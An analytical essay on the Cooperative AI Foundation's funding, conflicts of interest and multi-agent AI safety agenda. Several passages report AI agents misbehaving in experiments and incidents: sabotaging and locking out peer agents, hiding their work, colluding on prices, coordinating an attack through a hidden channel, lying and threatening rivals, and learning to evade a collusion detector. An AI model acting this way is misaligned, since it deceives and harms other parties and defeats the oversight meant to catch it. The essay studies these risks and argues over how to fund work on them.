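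The report's 44 authors come from 30 institutions, and they state that authorship doesn't mean endorsement of every claim. But a long author list can make a document look like a field's consensus even when a few people did most of the work. Hammond, CAIF's research director, led and edited the whole report and contributed to every section.

### Whether the overlap narrows anything

Overlap among authors, advisers and grantees could narrow research before anyone reviews a proposal. A labour lawyer who sees the same names in all three groups may decide that the money isn't meant for outsiders and never apply. Overlap could also affect which proposals are approved, because reviewers may more readily believe in ideas that resemble their own.

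Most proposals in the 2024 round were out of scope, so CAIF probably narrows the field more by how it defines cooperative AI than by favouring friends. If so, the people who write that definition have more influence than those who score the proposals.

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) lets its advisers, affiliates and contractors apply for grants. In its 2025 call, it said that it would manage conflicts of interest under its policies, and that external reviewers would "play an important role" in assessing such applications. It also told applicants that trustees could read their proposals if necessary, and that it wouldn't reveal who the reviewers were. The Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists a CAIF policy on trustees' conflicts of interest, but gives only the policy's title. In their guidelines for the 2026 joint call, the partners don't explain how they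 will handle conflicts, though each may have its own rules.

The trustees' rules matter more than they used to. In 2023 the trustees made the final decision only on grants above £200,000, but by the 2024 accounts CAIF had lowered the threshold to £50,000. Five of the 17 listed grants are above the old threshold and 14 are above the new one. The lower threshold puts a stronger check on CAIF's executives, but it also sends more decisions to a board on which three of the five members now work for Macroscopic or Google DeepMind.

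Outside reviewers only partly solve the problem, because they may also have ties to the funder. Suppose 20 of a field's 60 senior researchers have close ties to the funder. If the funder picks three of the 60 at random as reviewers, the chance that none has close ties is 40/60 × 39/59 × 38/58, or about 29%. The funder could search harder for reviewers without ties, but those reviewers would know less about the subject on average. For example, most of the economists and psychologists who could judge a proposal on bargaining between language models have met the people who work on it.

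CAIF's defenders can fairly reply that this is true of any specialised field, and that a funder who excluded everyone with a connection would end up with reviewers who couldn't tell good work from bad. Larger funders face the same trade-off. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its policy that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, but argues that these ties provide useful information as well as creating conflicts.

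CAIF already holds most of the evidence needed to show whether overlap affects its decisions. Suppose a new panel scored all the applications from one round with the names removed and put 40 in the top group. Ten were from people with ties to CAIF and 30 from people without. If CAIF had shortlisted five of the ten and five of the 30, people with ties would have been three times as likely to be shortlisted (50% against 17%) with equally good proposals. If the rates were about the same, critics would have to drop the charge of favouritism.

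Such a test would miss any bias that the panel shared with CAIF. A panel of only game theorists might rank the labour lawyer's proposal as low as CAIF did. Half the panel should therefore come from outside the field, and the most interesting proposals would be those on which the two halves disagreed.

It would cost much less to publish any conflicts of interest alongside each grant and say who recused themselves from the decision. CAIF could also reserve a fifth of a $1 million round for people with no ties to CAIF. That $200,000 would pay for roughly one median-sized grant, so CAIF would lose very little if the experiment failed.

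### Whether the circle has one outlook

People can know one another well and still disagree about what matters. Critics who say too few people set the agenda therefore need evidence that those people share assumptions and that outsiders would have chosen different problems.

The best-known argument for shared assumptions is about AI safety as a whole. In a 2024 paper on the epistemic culture of AI safety, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. They say this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and that its moral convictions become hard to separate from what it claims to know.

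Some of this also applies to the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF). It runs contests, a summer school and fellowships, and it judges projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, a framework that effective altruists popularised. Its backer has asked that job applicants share its longtermist and suffering-focused values. CAIF says it prioritises improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer. A funder who cared mainly about people harmed by AI systems this year would have different priorities.

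Other parts do not apply well here. Halpern, Parkes, Wellman and Conitzer were established computer scientists who studied interacting agents long before CAIF existed. They did not need a movement to interest them in the subject, though CAIF may have changed which parts of it they worked on. Tang, who joined the board in 2025, is best known for using technology to widen democratic participation in Taiwan.

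*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) offers some evidence of what a different group of researchers would choose to study. It compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,770 from the two main AI ethics conferences. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and harms that people already suffer, while the safety papers mostly focused on anticipating risks from AI's possible future capabilities. The two groups overlapped on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

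This comparison probably exaggerates the divide, because it sorts papers partly by where they came from. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used papers from CAIF, among other organisations, to represent AI safety. They warn against assuming that everyone in AI safety is a committed longtermist, and they think hasty attacks on either side drive away newcomers with mixed views.

Kasirzadeh is one of the taxonomy's 44 authors and gave guidance on every section. The taxonomy's ethics section, led by Nisarg Shah, covers problems that would be familiar to researchers at the ethics conferences. One is unfairness that builds up across systems. Suppose a lender, a landlord and an employer each use an AI agent, and each agent accepts people from a poor district 90% as often as equally qualified people from elsewhere. If the decisions are independent, someone from the poor district who needs all three approvals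 is only 73% as likely to get them (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An auditor who checked each agent separately might consider each agent's gap tolerable.

Ideas from outside the core group seem to get onto the agenda more easily than they get funded. The group that set the agenda was broad enough to include inequality between people with stronger and weaker agents, but none of CAIF's 17 listed grants is mainly about this problem, and the partners in the joint call leave it to others.

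The list also matters to people who will never apply for a grant. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) presented a short version of its draft taxonomy to the experts writing the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, and reports that later versions of the code included most of its additions on multi-agent risks. If CAIF's own account is right, a text by 44 people affected guidance for companies across Europe. That is a good reason to care who the 44 were, although the code would probably have been worse if its drafters had never heard of multi-agent risks.

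### The case for the early funders

Defenders of effective-altruist funders say these funders paid for this work when nobody else would. That is largely true of philanthropic funding for cooperative AI, since Macroscopic made its commitment years before ARIA launched its far larger programme.

The claim that too few people set the agenda is less accurate for research as a whole, because universities and DeepMind were already paying for work on interacting agents. Without Macroscopic, some of this research would have continued under other names. Work on threats, extortion and spite between AI systems would probably have shrunk the most, because few other funders were interested in it.

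The critics' complaint and this defence can both be true. An unusual moral outlook can lead someone to notice a real problem early and also make them slow to see other problems. A field with one generous backer may be better than no field but worse than a field with five.

Funding has become less concentrated. ARIA, a government agency with no stated commitment to longtermism, has a budget for secure agents that is more than four times what Macroscopic committed to CAIF in 2021. ARIA became interested in commitment and trust independently, which suggests that people can find these problems important without sharing Macroscopic's ethics.

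Funding sources have diversified more than ideas about what to study. The partners based their 2026 joint call largely on three papers from their own organisations, and the Cooperative AI Foundation lists "research agenda fit" among its criteria for judging proposals. Two of the three papers, the taxonomy and Google DeepMind's paper on patchwork AGI, share a co-author, Matija Franklin. When a new funder adopts an existing agenda, the field gains money but not another independent view of which problems to study.

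### Companies that deploy the agents

Company funding raises a separate concern because companies have products to sell. Google DeepMind, which builds AI agents, employs two of CAIF's five trustees and at least two of its seven advisers. Seven of the taxonomy's authors were also affiliated with DeepMind.

The board of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) included people from AI companies from the start. Its planned trustees in 2021 included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Amodei stayed until March 2025, and CAIF's backer was an early investor in Anthropic. The trustees are unpaid, but a seat on the board of a specialised funder lets a company's staff hear early what outside researchers are planning and say which plans they find convincing.

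Two papers from 2021 raise the concern that technology companies can influence academic research, though neither is about CAIF. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, arguing that both kinds of funding can buy goodwill and influence the questions researchers ask. Meredith Whittaker argued that academics who wanted to do leading AI research had come to depend on a few companies for data and computing power, so those companies could influence them without paying for a particular study.

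The comparison with tobacco is weak in one respect. Tobacco companies wanted the public to doubt that their product was dangerous, while Google DeepMind is publicly warning that interacting agents could be dangerous and is paying people to find out how. Whittaker's point about dependence applies better, because anyone who wants to simulate a thousand realistic agents needs access to frontier models, and the companies that sell that access can change its price or withdraw it.

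A company also has more reason to support research on some risks than on others. Suppose a company runs shopping agents that steer customers towards sellers who pay it a commission. If other agents defraud those customers, the customers will stop using the service, so the company has good reason to support research on fraud. It has much less reason to support research that measures the steering, because the steering makes it money. Company influence would then leave some topics unstudied, which is harder to notice than biased results.

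The agendas don't clearly fit this pattern. The taxonomy's section on governance covers restrictions on deployment and legal liability for harms, neither of which companies would obviously favour. The partners in the joint call are seeking ways to detect collusion, which could embarrass any company whose agents keep prices high. They do exclude governance work with no technical element, so a study of whether companies should delay deploying agents would have trouble qualifying. But part of that exclusion has an innocent explanation, since the partners are giving charitable money and rule out lobbying and attempts to influence legislation.

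In its defence, Google DeepMind argues that safety standards need a diverse community of independent researchers, and that outsiders should help because interactions between agents are becoming too complex for existing safety models. Its researchers also have knowledge that few academics do. They built the simulated worlds that CAIF used for both of its contests, and engineers who run large numbers of agents will often see new failures first. Under the call's terms, researchers normally keep the rights to what they produce.

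Access to real agents would be the most valuable thing a company could add. A researcher can simulate collusion between shopping agents, but only the companies that run them have records of what the agents did. Google DeepMind offered money when it announced the call but did not mention such records. If it shared them with researchers who were free to publish embarrassing findings, the case for its involvement would be much stronger.

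The joint call could provide unusually good evidence about company influence, because all the applicants answered the same invitation and different partners may fund different projects. If the partners say who funded what, readers can compare their choices. If Google DeepMind mostly funded work on fraud and market crashes, while Schmidt Sciences and ARIA funded work on harms that companies profit from, critics would have some direct evidence for their worry.

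## Whether the funded problems are the right ones

A few people could hold most of the influence over a field and still choose its problems well. The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) and its partners defend their choice by arguing that interactions among AI agents can cause serious harm even if each agent is safe on its own. They expect companies to solve some of these problems for commercial reasons, but others "to fall through the gaps". They argue that modest sums can bring progress on those, so philanthropists should pay for them. The argument needs all these premises, and each faces a serious objection.

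### Harm from interaction

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) provides some of the best evidence for the first premise. In one experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out, shut down one another's work and disguised their own. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, while 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

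Nobody had told the models to fight, and each instruction was harmless by itself. The truces suggest the problem may shrink as models improve, though Anthropic's strongest models often locked the others out before reaching a truce.

Copies of a model also tend to make the same mistake at the same time. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, the agents sent 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117.

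Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on any day. If the mistakes are independent, the firm gets about one a day, which its staff can fix. If the agents all react to the same trigger in the same way, the firm typically goes years without a mistake and then has 1,000 in one day. Testing one agent would give the same failure rate in both cases, so the firm has to test the agents together to tell which case it is in.

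A critic could reply that most of these failures begin with a single badly behaved agent. The fight over programming languages, for example, would not have started if the agent had asked its user before locking out a colleague. If aligning individual agents better would prevent most of the harm, perhaps funders should pay for that first.

### Whether alignment should come first

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the ARCHES agenda, had already argued against that order of priorities in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Critch scored ten existing fields on how much they help prevent human extinction from AI, or equally bad outcomes, and called the scores "entirely subjective". Six of the scores, all out of 10, are below.

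| Field | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Preference learning, in which a system learns what people want, is central to alignment. Critch scored it low because it mainly helps companies release products sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on rules for them.

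But Critch doesn't favour multi-agent work in general. Critch expects companies to use multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly to run fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. The projects Critch considers most promising get separately trained agents to cooperate when their interests compete, which is close to what CAIF wants. Even these could help machines cooperate with one another and leave humans out.

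The scores also raise doubts about CAIF's early grants. Critch gave agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they decide, only 3 for helpfulness. He names the groups led by Vincent Conitzer and Joseph Halpern as two of the three main sources of good work in the field, and CAIF has funded both. In the grants' defence, Critch considered the field extremely neglected and gave it the highest educational value of the ten.

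Critch prefers work on accountability and on computational social choice, which studies how algorithms can turn many people's preferences into group decisions. He argues that governments rarely demand what engineers say is impossible. If a technique for keeping companies' systems accountable is ten years away, companies can dismiss a law that requires it as unreasonable, but that excuse is much weaker once researchers have published a working version.

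In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, made the case for alignment, arguing that if developers could get each system to do what its user wants, existing institutions could handle much of the rest. Firms and governments would use such systems, and people's agents would deal with one another through markets and democracies. He agreed that important problems would remain, but thought solving them would mostly mean improving institutions, and doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do that.

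Critch replied that making everyone's agents more powerful doesn't automatically make a society healthier, and could speed up a destructive outcome. Systems also have to fit into society, for example by being transparent and visibly fair to people other than their users.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether existing institutions can keep up. Contract law and commercial custom already help human buyers settle disputes like the one over the air filters, and they may work nearly as well for agents that make a few deals a week. They are less likely to help when agents make thousands of decisions before anyone notices a dispute. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for the hospital and the school than for the overloaded job system.

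Even if Christiano is right about which problem is bigger, that doesn't settle where the next million dollars should go. Alignment already receives far more money, and Christiano explicitly denied wanting to put all hopes on it.

### The argument from neglect

The usual evidence that companies neglect multi-agent safety is a count of their papers. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, and none about multi-agent safety.

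The count of zero doesn't show that companies neglected multi-agent safety more than everyone else did. Delaney and colleagues searched company websites, then looked for keywords in the titles of papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. This method missed DeepMind's Melting Pot, and they acknowledge that the count understates DeepMind's work. Multi-agent safety also makes up only about 1.9% of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. If the companies had published on it at that rate, a set of 80 papers would still contain none about one time in five.

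Delaney and colleagues make a better argument, based on incentives. Customers and regulators know which company to blame when a single system fails, but they may not know when several companies' agents cause a failure together.

Suppose a clash between five companies' agents would cost the companies $10 million, split equally, and $3 million of research would prevent it. The research is worth funding because it would save them $7 million overall. But a company that funded it alone would spend $3 million to save $2 million, so none does. If one company ran all the agents, it would pay for the research. The five could also agree to contribute $600,000 each, but each would do better still if the other four paid.

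Delaney and colleagues expected safe interaction to become more useful to companies as they deployed more agents. But they still listed multi-agent safety among three subjects that companies would probably not gain much more incentive to study, and warned that progress might be slow without outside funding.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers papers on generative AI up to March 2025, found the same gap some months later. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than leading universities did (20% against 14%), but research on the safety of agents was "notably absent" from the companies' work, even though the market for agents was already growing fast.

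The companies have done much more since then, so the zero is now badly out of date. In December 2025 Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a plan for making markets of agents safe. Google DeepMind has also studied how hostile online environments can trap agents, and in June 2026 it joined the $10 million call. Anthropic published its experiments on conflict and collusion two months later.

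The forecast has held up better, because it was about incentives. Anthropic used only its own Claude models in its experiments, and it based the one on programming languages on something it had seen in real use. A company has good commercial reasons to stop its own agents from fighting, but less reason to study how they behave among agents from four competitors. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies may also worry about competition law if they run such tests together. A philanthropist can pay a university to run them without any company having to share secrets with a rival.

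In their call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ask applicants to show that commercial interests are unlikely to solve their problem, yet one of the partners, Google DeepMind, is a company. One explanation, as in the example of the five companies, is that a company may gladly help pay for research that it would never fund alone. Another possibility is that Google DeepMind would have paid for similar research anyway, in which case the subject is less neglected than the call implies. Google DeepMind announced only the total for the call, so its own share is unclear.

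### What experts think $10 million could do

For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. Respondents chose the broad categories they knew and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. A high score for importance meant solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of damage. A high score for tractability meant another $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress.

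O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages and ranked the 76 areas that had enough ratings. The number of people who rated each area is in brackets.

| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 7 | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| Multi-agent security | 8 | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| Safety and emergent functions in multi-agent interactions | 11 | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
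| Collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 17 | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
| Network effects and destabilising dynamics | 18 | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 |
| Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 56 | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 11.25 |
| Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 64 | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 9.80 |

The top five areas are close to what the joint call covers, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend multi-agent testbeds as a good use of less than $10 million. The last two areas are closer to the game theory that CAIF and its backer funded earlier. Experts thought funding would bring progress on mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested agents to good outcomes, but doubted that this progress would prevent disasters. Critch counts mechanism design as part of computational social choice, which got 7 out of 10 for helpfulness. We therefore can't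 rely on expert opinion to judge whether those early grants were a mistake.

The ranks are also fragile because there are so few ratings. The published average and variance imply that four of the seven people who rated the importance of multi-agent security answered 5 and three answered 4. If two of the people who answered 5 had answered 3, the area would have fallen from 8th place to a tie for 18th.

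Specialists may also overrate their own field. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people whose papers they had used as examples of each area, so most of those who rated multi-agent security probably work on it. They hoped the bias would be roughly even across areas, because every area had this problem.

Specialists sometimes rate their own subjects as unimportant. The three who rated "double descent", a topic in the theory of deep learning, gave it an average importance of only 2. But people can enjoy that theory without believing it saves lives, whereas many people study multi-agent safety because they expect it to prevent serious harm. Since the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much this affected the ratings. A repeat survey could also ask researchers in neighbouring fields to rate each area, and compare the two sets of scores.

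Even if the scores are right, they don't show that the joint call is large enough. Respondents considered an extra $10 million for each area, but the whole call is worth at most $10 million. An even split among its four clusters would give each $2.5 million, and the clusters are broader than the survey's areas.

Existing methods also may not transfer to frontier systems. Casper and Mindermann report that researchers have trained agents to cooperate more reliably, but that nobody has yet applied these techniques to frontier systems. This could mean that a modest grant would achieve a lot, or that the methods work only in simple games.

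### Incidents with one owner

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes three cases. Agents secretly coordinated an attack on another company while OpenAI was testing them. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, agents built on an Anthropic model coordinated across runs that were supposed to be separate. Hackers split a spying campaign into harmless-looking tasks and got copies of Claude to carry them out.

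These cases support the premise that groups of agents can do serious harm, but none resembles the hospital and the school, because a single developer, tester or attacker was running all the agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners designed their funding call around agents with different principals, and they exclude solutions that need one overseer controlling everything. A critic could fairly ask why they favour a type of system that is still uncommon over the type that has already caused trouble.

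Other work gives more space to agents with one owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, has a full chapter on agents under a single governing party. Casper and Mindermann also list what teams of agents serving one user need, such as safe ways to delegate and protection against failures that spread.

The funders' best answer is that a single owner has both the power and the motive to fix its own agents. According to Anderson, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests, and it should not need charitable funding to switch it back on. This answer is weaker when outsiders bear some of the harm, as they did here, because the owner may spend too little on prevention.

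The partners also invite research on much of the behaviour in these incidents, including hidden communication and the splitting of forbidden tasks. A method that detects collusion among several owners' agents should usually work for one owner too, since that owner can see more, but a method that works for one owner may not work for several. Some cheap and useful remedies depend on one owner's control. Anderson recommends that developers monitor agents with a different model, ideally from a different family, so that the two don't fail in the same way. A project that tested this only inside one company would have trouble qualifying for this funding.

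The hacking case is hard to classify because the hackers directed the agents but Anthropic supplied the model. Suppose the hackers had divided 12 tasks equally among models from three companies. Each company would have seen only four harmless requests, not the whole plan. Detecting the plan would need cooperation between organisations with different interests, which is the subject of the joint call.

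The incidents don't settle the dispute over alignment either. Anderson thinks OpenAI's agents would probably not have found their hidden channel unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which supports Christiano's emphasis on single systems. But some agents then treated their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue and used techniques that other agents had shared. Individual misbehaviour seems to have started the attack, and interaction between agents seems to have made it worse. Anderson works for CAIF, which has an interest in that conclusion, and outside investigations are continuing.

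### Cooperation that helps the wrong people

OpenAI believes one cause of the attack was training its agents to work under the direction of a coordinating agent. Developers want agents to do this for ordinary teamwork, but the training may also have made them more likely to go along with a misbehaving group. This is close to Critch's worry about machines that cooperate too well.

Training agents to resist one another has its own dangers. Anderson reports that Claude lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business contest after Anthropic trained it to do business tasks and resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of a later model.

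Agents may not need special training to collude. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a market where they all sold the same product and had the same costs. When the agents could communicate privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

Agents need some way to tell which colleagues are reliable, because making them generally more trusting or more suspicious won't solve the problem. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions in which one colleague disagrees with all the others. In ten, the dissenter knows something crucial, and in the other ten the dissenter is lying. An agent that always believes the dissenter gets ten decisions wrong, and so does an agent that never does. Anthropic found both kinds of error in its experiments, and notes that people rely on reputations, courts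 and peer review to help them decide whom to trust.

This supports the funders' decision to fund reputation systems and other infrastructure instead of work on making agents more cooperative. Their rule against funding general cooperative capabilities without a clear safety motivation probably does little harm, because companies already want agents that work well together and will pay for them.

A safety motivation doesn't guarantee a safe result, however. If researchers publish a tool that catches 90% of collusion, and a developer penalises every case it catches during training, the agents can improve their score either by giving up collusion or by learning the kinds the tool misses. The tool might then detect almost no collusion whether or not the agents had stopped colluding. Anderson makes the same point about using a language model to grade agents' behaviour. Funders could reduce this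 risk by asking applicants how they would keep some tests out of training, and by paying for tests to be replaced regularly.

### The missing lawyers and economists

If companies underinvest in this research, a philanthropist could fund work on liability rules instead of paying for the research directly. In the earlier example, none of the five companies would spend $3 million because each expected to bear only a fifth of the $10 million loss. If courts put the whole loss on the company that could most cheaply have prevented the clash, that company would save $7 million by funding the research itself. Spending a few hundred thousand dollars on working out such a rule could be worth more than another technical grant if legislators or courts adopted it.

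The joint call focuses on technical research and excludes purely legal and policy research. This is a reasonable choice for a fund of this size, but the partners justify the call by pointing to a failure of incentives, and the exclusion rules out a study of how the law could correct that failure.

The expert survey can't show whether this was a good decision, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance off their list, and only 7% of the respondents who gave their background were mainly experts in public policy or governance. Christiano's comments are more relevant. He suggests that improving institutions may do as much good as nearly anything else and won't look like AI research.

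More legal research won't necessarily produce better law. In the same discussion, Daniel Filan warned that demands for accountability can produce bad rules, such as ones that favor established companies over new competitors. A rule that made companies liable for every clash between agents might also lead them to bar their agents from dealing with outsiders.

Leaving a subject out of one call for proposals doesn't necessarily crowd it out. Lawyers and economists have other sources of money, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published its own memo on governing multi-agent AI in September 2026. Legal and economic research would suffer if universities hired for subjects that had new grants, or if the few people who understand both law and AI agents moved to technical projects. There is no good evidence yet that either has happened.

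An economist, a lawyer and a computer scientist could still apply to the joint call together to test liability rules on simulated agents. They might find that one rule halves clashes, but they would also need to know whether a court could establish whose agent was at fault and whether a small company could afford the damages. Answering those questions would take the lawyer much of a year, and the team might need another funder for that work.
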